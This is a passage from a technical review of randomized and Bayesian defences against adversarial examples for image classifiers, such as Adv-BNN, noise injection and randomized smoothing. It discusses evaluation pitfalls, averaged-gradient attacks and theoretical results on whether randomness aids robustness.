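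Scaling down the KL term also departs from standard variational inference, because minimising the loss plus λ times the KL term is equivalent to counting every training picture 1/λ times. With λ = 1/50, the 5,000 training pictures of STL-10 count as 250,000, and the distribution over the weights becomes much narrower than the data justify. Liu and colleagues used λ = 1 on CIFAR-10, so that network differs from standard variational inference only in its adversarial likelihood.

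Adv-BNN keeps only three parts of the Bayesian method, namely a prior that regularises, a trained amount of noise for each weight, and prediction by averaging. The noise no longer measures how uncertain the weights are given the data. A defence doesn't need this measure to classify correctly, but theorems about the robustness of exact Bayesian posteriors do not apply to Adv-BNN.

### What Liu and colleagues measured

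Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture. They used a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 and a smaller convolutional network for STL-10. They intended STL-10 and ImageNet-143 as harder tests, because STL-10 has few training images, each 96 pixels square, and ImageNet-143 has many more classes than CIFAR-10 and only 18,073 training images. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD. The table gives test accuracies from 2018, with perturbation bounds as fractions of the full pixel range, so 0.035 is about 9/255.

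| Dataset | Bound | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (clean) | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| | 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 | 0 (clean) | 63.2% | 59.9% |
| | 0.015 | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 (clean) | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| | 0.004 | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% |
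| | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% |

At the middle bounds, Adv-BNN leads by 14.3 points on CIFAR-10, 10.2 on STL-10 and 16.3 on ImageNet-143. These gains are much larger than the 6.8 points that parametric noise injection gained on ResNet-20, although the architectures and bounds differ. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy is 0.6 to 3.3 points lower, but Liu and colleagues note that a smaller λ could recover the lost accuracy.

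Their explanation concerns how well adversarial training generalises. To first order, the worst perturbation within the bound adds ε times the size of the gradient to the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

Adversarial training therefore keeps the loss from changing quickly around the training pictures, but the loss still changes quickly around test pictures. Liu and colleagues combined adversarial training with random weights in the hope that the randomness would carry the smoothness over to test pictures.

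A more basic weakness is that the measurements come from a single-draw attack, which uses fresh weights at each gradient step. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise cancels out over many steps by the law of large numbers. But PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a step based on an unusual draw moves a pixel just as far as a step based on a typical one. The attack therefore averages signs rather than gradients, and only 20 of them in a 20-step attack. Extending it to 1,000 steps hardly changed the accuracy, but that test has the same flaw as the 100-step attack on parametric noise injection. The ImageNet-143 results are also suspicious. Raising the bound from 0.004 to 0.01 lowers accuracy by 14.6 points for adversarial training and only 4.5 for Adv-BNN, which could mean either that Adv-BNN is robust or that the attack makes poor use of the larger bound. Retests with averaged gradients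 found considerably less robustness.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well adversarial examples transfer between networks. They divided the accuracy a network loses on examples made against another network by the accuracy it loses on examples made against itself. The ratio was about 0.85 in both directions between an undefended network and a Bayesian one without adversarial training, so the two share most of their weaknesses. It was 0.5 to 0.6 among Adv-BNN, adversarial training and random self-ensemble. These ratios don't show whether Adv-BNN is more robust than adversarial training, because the denominator is too small if the attack made against the network itself is weak.

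### Later versions and the attacks on them

Wicker and colleagues tried to avoid relying on attacks by using interval bound propagation. This method starts from the range of values that each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. If the true class still scores highest in the worst case, no perturbation within the bound can change the prediction. They used these ranges in training, to obtain a guaranteed lower limit on the robust likelihood, and in testing. On MNIST at a bound of 0.1, training on PGD examples gave about 80% accuracy under PGD, but interval bound propagation could certify none of it. Training with the ranges gave similar accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy of up to 75%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy reached 50% at a bound of only 1/255, for a small network with clean accuracy around 60%. The guarantee applies to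 a known set of sampled weights. If the network draws new weights for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

Their attack results are less reliable than the certificates, which don't depend on any attack. Feng and colleagues found that the attack code applied the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, twice. This flattens the probabilities and weakens the attack. The code also averaged gradients incorrectly. One network, trained on pictures of clothing, had scored 40% at a bound of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues put the figure at around 6% with the errors fixed.

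Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense*, addressed the shape of the distribution. A posterior over network weights usually has many separate peaks, and a single Gaussian covers only one of them. They replaced it with ten "particles", each a complete set of weights, and trained them together by Stein variational gradient descent:

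$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - a \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j} L - \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{\theta_j} k(\theta_j, \theta_i)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the step size, and the kernel $k$ is close to one for similar particles and close to zero for distant ones. The first part moves each particle in directions that lower the loss of the particles near it. The second pushes particles apart, with a strength set by γ.

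They also added a penalty equal to the difference in information gain between a clean picture and its perturbed version. Information gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is large when the particles are individually confident but disagree. The penalty is meant to keep the particles from disagreeing more under attack than without it. It would also be zero if all ten particles were identical, which the repulsion between them discourages.

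Doan and colleagues reused the architectures, bounds and step counts of Adv-BNN but averaged the gradient over ten draws or particles at each step. The results at 0.035 are:

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | STL-10, clean | STL-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 63.2% | 27.4% |
| Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 37.7% | 59.9% | 31.4% |
| Ten particles | – | – | 63.6% | 36.6% |
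| Ten particles with information gain | 83.6% | 50.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |

This is a stronger test than the one in 2018, because ten particles are few enough for the attack to include all of them, which leaves no randomness in the gradient. The accuracy also stopped falling after 20 steps. But the comparison with adversarial training favours the new method, because ten particles hold ten times as many weights as the single adversarially trained network, and the paper doesn't compare them with an ensemble of ten deterministic networks. The figures for adversarial training also match those of 2018 at every bound, so they probably come from the older paper.

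To rule out gradient masking, Doan and colleagues ran the Square attack, a black-box method that tries random changes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.9% under this attack and 50.2% under the white-box attack, which they took as evidence that gradients were not misleading. This evidence is weak. The Square attack lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points, although adversarial examples were known to exist for at least another 28.7% of the pictures, so it was unlikely to find any that the white-box attack had missed.

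In another experiment, they attacked single particles at a bound of 0.015 and tested the resulting examples on the others. Each particle misclassified every example made against it, while the others classified most of them correctly. By comparison, ordinary adversarial training keeps 58.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that bound. The robustness of the ten particles thus seems to come almost entirely from their disagreement, and it would fail against perturbations that fool most of them at once. The theorem in the paper's title limits the difference between errors on clean pictures and errors on the adversarial examples generated in training, so it doesn't rule out such perturbations.

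Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, returned to the statistical foundations. They treat the attacker as a random channel that turns a picture $x$ into a perturbed picture $x'$, and average the likelihood over it:

$$p(y \mid x, \theta) = \int p(y \mid x', \theta)\,p(x' \mid x, \theta)\,dx'$$

For fixed weights, these probabilities add up to one over the classes, so the posterior is valid. If the channel always returns the worst perturbation, and training optimizes a single setting of the weights under a flat prior, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Arce and colleagues also prove that an earlier scheme by Ye and Zhu (2018) has no valid posterior. The scheme alternates between sampling weights that lower the loss and sampling adversarial data that raise it, and no joint distribution has both of these as its conditionals.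 Arce and colleagues' own experiments depart from the formula because several of the channels use the true label to construct the perturbation, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

Their image tests use a small Bayesian convolutional network on MNIST, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 2, so the results are weak evidence about CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under 50 steps of PGD, accuracy was 6% for the undefended network, 14% for the adversarial training baseline and 70% for a network trained on a mixture of randomised attacks, which had 97% accuracy on clean images. But the baseline was trained on one-step attacks, which Mądry and colleagues had already found insufficient against PGD at larger bounds. Training on similar one-step examples with added random noise reached 67%. The comparison therefore shows that randomising the attack can strengthen one-step adversarial training,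 but not whether the method improves on training against PGD.

Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of objective in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, where the aim was for a model that outlines objects in pictures to be uncertain where it makes mistakes. They trained part of the model using random internal features, a scaled KL term and adversarial inputs with changed colours and bent shapes. They describe this as training for calibration rather than worst-case robustness.

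## Deciding which classifier is defended and when an attack counts as successful

Parametric noise injection predicts from a single random draw, whereas Adv-BNN averages predictions over several, so their published robust accuracies measure different things even under the same attack and perturbation bound. Robust accuracy is well defined for a random network only once the evaluator has fixed how many draws go into a prediction, what the attacker knows about the noise, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

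### One draw or an average of many

Let $p(x')$ be the share of draws that classify a perturbed picture $x'$ correctly. A network that answers from one draw is right with probability $p(x')$. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes this share smallest, so robust accuracy is

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p(x')\Big]$$

If the network takes a majority vote over many draws, the result depends almost entirely on whether $p(x')$ is above one half. The table shows the chance that a two-class network withstands the attack, for each prediction rule and number of times the attacker may submit the same picture.

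| Share of draws that are right | One draw, 1 attempt | One draw, 20 attempts | Vote of 101 draws, 1 attempt | Vote of 101 draws, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | under 0.1% | 98% | 65% |
| 40% | 40% | under 0.1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting can raise or lower robust accuracy. With ten classes, the true class can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several classes. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes works similarly, except that confident draws count for more.

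As the number of draws grows, the averaged output approaches a fixed function of the picture. Randomness then gives very little protection, because the attacker can compute nearly the same function from other draws. The averaged network may still be robust, but for the same reason as a deterministic ensemble, whose members offset each other's errors.

Under attack, the error rate of a vote over unlimited draws is at most twice that of the single-draw network. The vote fails only on pictures for which the attacker can push $p(x')$ to one half or below, and each of these adds at least one half to the single-draw network's expected errors. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a related result for a vote over a large enough set of fixed draws, which is an ordinary deterministic classifier.

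### What the attacker knows about the noise

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture before classifying it. The attacker knows the possible sizes but not the pattern that the defence will use. The network kept 32.8% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, which was optimised against a small, fixed set of patterns. An attack over many more patterns was described there as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence with such an attack and found that the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set. An evaluator who hides the random draw from the attacker therefore still has to let the attacker sample the noise freely.

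A stronger attacker also knows the drawn values, perhaps because the random number generator's seed has leaked. Each prediction then comes from a known deterministic network, and the attacker can tailor a perturbation to it.

### Repeated attempts

If a single-draw network misclassifies a picture 10% of the time, an attacker who submits it 20 times gets at least one error with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls this the "nag factor". The attacker needs only the predicted class, not gradients.

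They measured the effect on a network that classifies each picture by a vote over noisy copies of it, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose, even with the usual 100 copies per vote. A version that reused the same noise for every prediction gave the same answer each time, so repetition didn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that the random version is always more vulnerable than the version with fixed noise. This holds on average over the choice of fixed noise, and only if the attacker picks the picture without regard to that noise. An attacker who knows the noise can optimise against it.

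Randomness can also cause errors that have nothing to do with the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this for a defence that cleans pictures with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Because the model's output varies, the defence sometimes misclassifies pictures that it otherwise gets right. Suppose an attack program checks the prediction after every step and stops at the first error. If 1% of random draws misclassify the unaltered picture, 100 checks will produce an error 63% of the time even without any perturbation. Evaluators should therefore score the finished picture with fresh draws, or state that the attacker had 100 attempts.

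### Whether randomness can help in principle

One theoretical approach limits how much an attack can change a noisy network's output. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, consider Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to the output of one layer. Suppose a perturbation can move that layer's noise-free output by at most a Euclidean distance Δ. The clean and the perturbed picture then produce two Gaussians of the same shape, and the KL divergence between them is at most $d = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Later layers can't increase it, because processing a random value never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. This gives a limit on the accuracy lost under attack:

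$$\text{accuracy lost} \;\le\; 1 - e^{-d}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big]$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy of the network's random answer to picture $x$. The limit holds for any attack that doesn't depend on the draw, but it is loose. If the noise splits the answers evenly between two classes, the formula gives a limit of one half even without an attack. At 8/255, a perturbation of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. For the strongest noise that Pinot and colleagues added to the image (σ = 0.25 for pixel values between 0 and 1), $d$ is then about 24, so the formula allows a total loss of accuracy.

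The theorem also doesn't cover the default form of parametric noise injection. The theorem requires noise that spreads the outputs in every direction, but weight noise can't do this in the first convolution of a ResNet-20, which has 432 weights and 16,384 outputs. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the theory to a more general class of random classifiers.

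Pinot and colleagues measured 58.7% accuracy for their noisy network under 20-step PGD with 80 draws per gradient, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. But an ordinary network without noise kept 38.4% under the same attack, whereas PGD at about this bound had reduced the accuracy of Rakin and colleagues' undefended ResNet-20 to zero, so the attack was probably too weak. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

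A different approach compares a random network with the deterministic networks it draws from. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, start with the share of draws that the attacker can fool using a separate perturbation for each. They subtract the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player has to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. If $R$ is the error rate under the best attack and $h$ is the classifier fixed by one draw, then

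$$R(\text{random network}) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[R(h)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\text{gap}(x,y)\big]$$

The first term on the right is also the error rate against an attacker who learns the draw in advance, so the average gap is exactly what the defender gains by keeping the draw secret.

Randomising beats the best deterministic network in the set only if this gain exceeds the amount by which the average draw is worse than that network. In one of their examples, every linear classifier has an error rate under attack of at least 1/3, but choosing at random between two of them lowers it to 1/4. In an extreme example, the attacker can fool every classifier in the set but needs a different perturbation for each, so randomising lowers the error rate from 1 to 0. If the decision boundaries are parallel, the gain is zero and randomising doesn't help. Draws of a network with weak weight noise are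 probably closer to the parallel case, since they share most of their parameters.

This changes if the designer may use a larger set of deterministic classifiers. Suppose there are two classes, and let $s(x)$ be the share of draws that choose class 1. A threshold classifier answers "class 1" whenever $s(x)$ exceeds some fixed value $t$. For a picture of class 0, the perturbation that raises $s$ the most is the attacker's best choice against every threshold, so hiding the threshold from the attacker doesn't help. The random network's error rate is therefore at least the average of the threshold classifiers' error rates, and at least one of them has an error rate no higher than that average.

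This result covers noise on weights as well as inputs. It means that for two classes, some averaged version of a random network, with a suitable threshold, is at least as robust as the version that uses a single draw. The averaged version usually can't be written as one network of the original architecture, so randomness can still help a designer who can use only one such network. Randomness doesn't help if the allowed set of classifiers already contains the threshold classifiers, as the set of all measurable classifiers does.

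Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) seem to contradict this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They prove, also for two classes, that a random mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier. But in their theorem the attacker incurs a penalty κ for each altered picture. Let $h_1$ be any classifier and $h_2$ the best response to the optimal attack on it. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $q$ and $h_2$ otherwise, where $q$ is greater than both κ and 1 − κ.

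Against $h_1$ alone, the attacker gains 1 − κ from each picture near the boundary. Against the mixture, altering the picture gains only $q$ − κ, because $h_2$ correctly classifies every altered version the attack can produce. Leaving it unaltered gains 1 − $q$, because $h_2$ misclassifies the original. Both gains are less than 1 − κ. The mixture also makes some pictures farther from the boundary vulnerable, but only through $h_2$. Fooling $h_2$ alone gains 1 − $q$, which is less than the penalty κ for altering a picture, so the attacker leaves these pictures unaltered. A standard robustness test has no such penalty, so the attacker would exploit these pictures too.

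They also trained such a mixture on CIFAR-10 and reported 55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, against 42% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) repeated the experiment with ResNet-20s. The mixture scored 61.1% when PGD followed the gradient of the average loss, but 40.7% under an attack that targets the classifiers in turn and rejects any step that increases the share of them that answer correctly. A single adversarially trained network scored 45.7%. The gradient of the average loss can point between the directions that would fool each classifier, so following it may fool neither. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) also warns that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective.

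Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a classifier that chooses at random among three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the examples made against the others, yet the classifier's accuracy fell from 43.4% under PGD on the average loss to 14.9% under Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack. The failure of examples made against one network to fool the others is therefore poor evidence that no single perturbation fools most of them.

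With more than two classes, randomness can help even if every deterministic classifier is allowed. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points, each from a different class, arranged in a ring. The attacker can move any two neighbours to a shared position, where a deterministic classifier can give only one of their two labels. Such a classifier can protect at most two of the five points, so its error rate is at least 3/5. A random classifier can give each of the two labels half the time at every shared position, which reduces the error rate to 1/2. In other constructions, randomness lowers the error rate by nearly 1/2.

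This advantage requires pictures of different classes that the attacker can make identical. At 8/255, two such pictures can differ by at most 16/255 in any pixel value, and such pairs must be rare among photographs. If the given pictures include no such pairs, some deterministic classifier makes no errors on them under attack.

The theories all use the expected error against an attacker who doesn't know the random draw, and in all of them keeping the draw secret helps only if no single perturbation fools every vulnerable draw. Pinot and colleagues' 2019 noise theorem doesn't address whether a deterministic network could do as well. The other results do, and the answer depends on the classifiers allowed, the number of classes and the penalties on the attacker. For a fixed architecture such as ResNet-20, randomness may help, but none of the theorems shows that trained noise does.

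### The practical case against randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness whenever possible, partly because fixed-noise versions of their defences performed much like the random ones under PGD. When the defence voted over five or more noisy copies, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust, so the benefit came from combining several answers. The two versions also performed nearly identically for a defence that uses an energy model to move the picture towards more typical data.

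The diffusion-based defence fits less well. It scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when alternating between two, and 88% with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version kept most of the robustness, but the 21-point difference is large. It could come from a real benefit of secrecy or from PGD receiving gradients from changing patterns. Alternating between three patterns already matched fresh noise, and an attacker could easily average over three.

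They also argue that randomness makes testing harder. It weakens black-box attacks, which evaluators use to detect gradient masking, and it prevents a direct search for adversarial examples on a grid. They demonstrated the grid search on a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, searching subspaces of up to six dimensions. The grid search found 95% of the pictures known to be vulnerable, while a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92%.

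The best reply to Lucas and colleagues comes from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, who say they are interested in average accuracy over the long run, for which a single success among many attempts is the wrong measure. Which success criterion fits depends on the use. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can retry easily and needs to succeed only once, whereas a system that locks an account after one suspicious attempt prevents retries. Fixing the noise also loses any matching penny gap if the attacker learns the fixed values. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness helps against black-box attacks that rely on many queries. Their advice to also test a deterministic counterpart is sound under either criterion.

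### Certified guarantees from input noise

Lucas and colleagues tested the voting method called randomized smoothing, which uses Gaussian noise and lets the classifier abstain if the vote is close. The vote shares give a statistical guarantee that no attack with a perturbation below a certain Euclidean length changes the answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the individual noisy predictions it combines, and it is lost if the attacker knows the noise in advance. It doesn't extend to parametric noise injection on weights or to Adv-BNN.

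### What an evaluation should print

Some evaluations already state many of their conditions. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) lists 200 PGD steps with a step size of 0.007, 20 draws per gradient and a fixed subset of 512 pictures. It uses the random version of AutoAttack for random defences and the standard version for static ones. With 512 pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about two points, so the number of pictures matters when the claimed gain is small. For a network that answers from one draw, a complete statement might read:

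We used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. The network makes each prediction from a single new noise draw. The attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution and can sample from it, but doesn't know the values drawn at test time. The attack is PGD with 100 steps of 2/255, five random starts and 20 noise draws per gradient. We chose the best start for each image using separate draws, then scored the resulting adversarial image on 100 new draws. We report the average share of correct answers, the share of images that survive 20 attempts, and clean accuracy under the same prediction rule. We also report all three figures for the same network with its noise fixed to values that the attacker knows, and for the deterministic baseline.

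## Attacking a random network with averaged gradients

Before each step, the averaged-gradient attack estimates the gradient of the average loss over random draws of the network, to find a perturbation that works against most draws. Athalye and colleagues applied it to random defences in 2018, using a technique Athalye had introduced with other co-authors the year before.

### The algorithm

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ be the concrete classifiers that $m$ independent draws produce. The attack replaces the gradient in PGD with an average over them:

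$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + a\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta_j, x_t, y)\Big)\Big)$$

This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The full procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation bound.
2. Make $m$ new draws and compute the gradient with respect to the picture for each.
3. Average the gradients, move every pixel value by $a$ in the direction of the average's sign, and project back into the allowed range.
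4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the planned number of steps is reached.
5. Score the finished picture on draws that the attack has not used.

The Adv-BNN paper uses this attack with $m = 1$. The draws in step 2 should be new each time. An attack that reuses the same few draws optimises the picture only against the classifiers those draws produce, which was the flaw in the original test of random resizing and padding.

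### What it did to earlier random defences

Athalye and colleagues attacked several random defences, including stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a one-step attack. By averaging gradients over 10 draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. They also had to repair a numerical fault that made the gradients explode, so the drop in accuracy wasn't due to averaging alone.

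Against random resizing and padding, the attack lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. A stricter test, meant to rule out lucky draws, counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the picture 10 times out of 10. Accuracy was still 0% for resizing and padding, and below 10% for activation pruning, so the perturbations worked against nearly every draw.

Averaging may not have been necessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the published attacks on five random defences in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), using a single random draw per step and adjusting the step size and number of steps. Against resizing and padding, 200 single-draw steps succeeded on every picture, while the averaged attack had used 30,000 gradients per picture. Against the other four, the single-draw attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of pictures. Gao and colleagues conclude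 that these defences contained too little randomness to stop ordinary PGD.

With stronger noise, averaging did help. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet photographs, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and tried to force a particular wrong answer. An attack that took 100 steps and averaged gradients over 10 noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of pictures, compared with 34.8% for an attack of 1,000 single-draw steps, which computes the same number of gradients.

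### A toy example

A simple model shows how the number of draws, the step size and the number of steps interact. Suppose the average loss is linear in the picture, so its gradient is the same everywhere within the bound. Suppose also that, for each pixel value, the gradient from a single draw is Gaussian with a mean of 0.2 times its standard deviation. Because the mean is positive, the best perturbation raises each pixel value by the full ε.

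Averaging $m$ draws leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt m$. The averaged gradient therefore has the right sign with probability

$$p = \Phi(0.2\sqrt{m})$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This gives 58% for one draw, 84% for 25 and 98% for 100.

PGD keeps only the sign, so the pixel value moves up by $a$ with probability $p$ and down by $a$ otherwise, and it stays put if the move would take it past the bound. With $a = \varepsilon/4$, starting from the original picture, there are nine possible positions from −ε to +ε. In the long run the pixel value must move up from any position as often as it comes back down from the next one. If $\pi_k$ is the share of time spent at position $k$, then

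$$\pi_k\,p = \pi_{k+1}\,(1-p)$$

Each position is therefore $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as the one below it. For one draw this ratio is 1.38, so the pixel value is at the correct edge 29% of the time and its average position is 0.47ε. Since the loss is linear, the attack achieves 47% of the largest possible increase in the average loss. For 25 draws the ratio is 5.3 and the attack achieves 94%.

| Draws per step | Sign is right | Share of worst-case loss increase, steps of ε/4 | Steps of ε/10 |
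|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% | 74% |
| 25 | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% | over 99% |

Smaller steps help because the walk settles the same average number of steps from the edge, whatever their size. If the opposite edge is too far away to matter, the average gap is $(1-p)/(2p-1)$ steps. For one draw that is 2.65 steps, or about a quarter of the bound when each step is a tenth of it. With steps of a hundredth, a single-draw attack would reach 97% of the bound, but it would need about 630 steps to get from the original picture to the edge. A long attack with small steps thus averages the gradients over time, which fits the success of Gao and colleagues' single-draw attacks.

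This substitute works only if the sign of a single gradient is right more often than wrong. Suppose a gradient is −1 in 60% of draws and +3 in the other 40%. Its mean is +0.6, so raising the pixel value increases the average loss. But the single-draw walk steps down more often than up, so it settles near the wrong edge, and smaller steps bring it even closer to that edge. An average of 25 draws has the right sign 93% of the time. Real gradients may well be this lopsided if a few draws are much easier to fool than the rest.

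### Why a plateau doesn't prove convergence

Parametric Noise Injection and Adv-BNN both lengthened their single-draw attacks and took the levelling-off of accuracy as evidence that the attack had reached its full strength. In the toy example, a single-draw attack with steps of ε/4 reaches 24% of the worst-case loss increase after 7 steps, 39% after 20, 45% after 40 and 47% after 100. Further steps add nothing visible, although more than half of the possible increase is still missing. The curve is flat because steps in the wrong direction, away from the edge, now cancel steps in the right direction, towards it.

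An attack that has truly converged also produces a flat curve, so the plateaus of the two defences don't prove that the single-draw attacks were weak either.

Adv-BNN is a real example of a misleading plateau. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) attacked the published STL-10 network for 150 steps and found that further steps no longer raised the success rate. At a bound of 0.035, the network had 37.6% accuracy under the single-draw attack, but averaging gradients lowered this to 30.3%.

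With a fixed step size, the loss can level off too early even on a deterministic network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps on such networks and saw the loss plateau early at values that a better attack exceeded. They call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of iterations. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at intervals. It halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. On a random network, shrinking the steps should also reduce the harm from wrong gradient signs, but progress is harder to measure because the loss is noisy.

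### Averaging losses or averaging predictions

The attack above averages the loss of each draw. A network that averages its class probabilities before answering calls for a different target. Write $p_j$ for the probability that draw $j$ gives the true class. The two candidates for the attacker to maximise, and their gradients, are

$$\frac1m\sum_j\big(-\log p_j\big) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; -\frac1m\sum_j\frac{1}{p_j}\nabla p_j$$

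$$-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_j p_j\Big) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; -\frac{1}{\sum_j p_j}\sum_j\nabla p_j$$

The mean of the losses weights each draw by $1/p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that draw $j$ gives the true class, while the loss of the mean prediction weights all draws equally. Suppose one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The mean of the losses then gives the second draw, which is already fooled, 900 times the weight of the first, which still classifies the input correctly.

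In this example, lowering the second probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 raises the mean of the losses by 1.15 but reduces the average probability by less than 0.0005. Lowering the first from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the mean of the losses by only 0.06 but reduces the average probability by 0.05. An attack on the mean of the losses can therefore keep increasing that mean by making fooled draws more confidently wrong, without changing the network's answer.

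The factor of 900 overstates the difference in practice, because $\nabla p_j$ is small when $p_j$ is close to 0 or 1. With two classes, $\nabla p_j = p_j(1-p_j)\nabla z_j$, where $z_j$ is the difference between the two raw class scores. In terms of $\nabla z_j$, the mean of the losses gives the fooled draw 10 times the weight of the resisting draw, while the loss of the mean prediction gives the resisting draw 90 times the weight of the fooled draw.

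*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes an attack on a classifier that votes over noisy copies of a picture. Each step of the attack averages the gradients of the individual losses over 1,000 noise draws, though the paper concedes that this is "not actually the attack objective of interest". Its successor, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), instead attacks the loss of the averaged prediction and argues that this is the right problem for a classifier that averages probabilities. It also reports that the resulting pictures fool the voting classifier.

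The loss of the mean prediction also suits a network that answers from one draw, because when most draws are confident, the average probability is close to the share of draws that are right. It adds negligible computation. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attacker can compute $\nabla p_j$ one draw at a time, add the results and ignore the common factor.

Neither loss always gives the stronger attack, though. A draw that assigns the right answer a probability near one contributes hardly any gradient to the loss of the mean prediction, so an attack on that loss may do little to change the draws that most need changing. A careful evaluator runs both attacks and keeps the more harmful image. If the loss is linear in the network's outputs, such as the gap between the raw scores of two fixed classes, the two losses are equal.

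### What averaging cannot remove

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analysed why random networks can survive even an attack that uses many draws. They distinguish the draws that the attacker uses to compute a perturbation δ from the draws that the network later uses to answer. Let $M_c$ be the margin in the answering network, meaning the averaged score of the true class minus that of class $c$. Let $\alpha_c$ be the angle between δ and the direction in which this margin shrinks fastest. If the scores are linear in the picture, the network answers correctly exactly when, for every wrong class $c$,

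$$\cos\alpha_c \le 0 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{M_c}{\|\nabla M_c\|\,\cos\alpha_c} > \|\delta\|$$

The fraction is the distance to the decision boundary along the attack direction. This distance is shortest when the attacker uses the best direction, which makes the angle zero. At 60 degrees the perturbation must be twice as long, and at 90 degrees no length is enough. The distance depends on margin and gradient size in the same way for a deterministic network, but the attacker can compute the best direction exactly.

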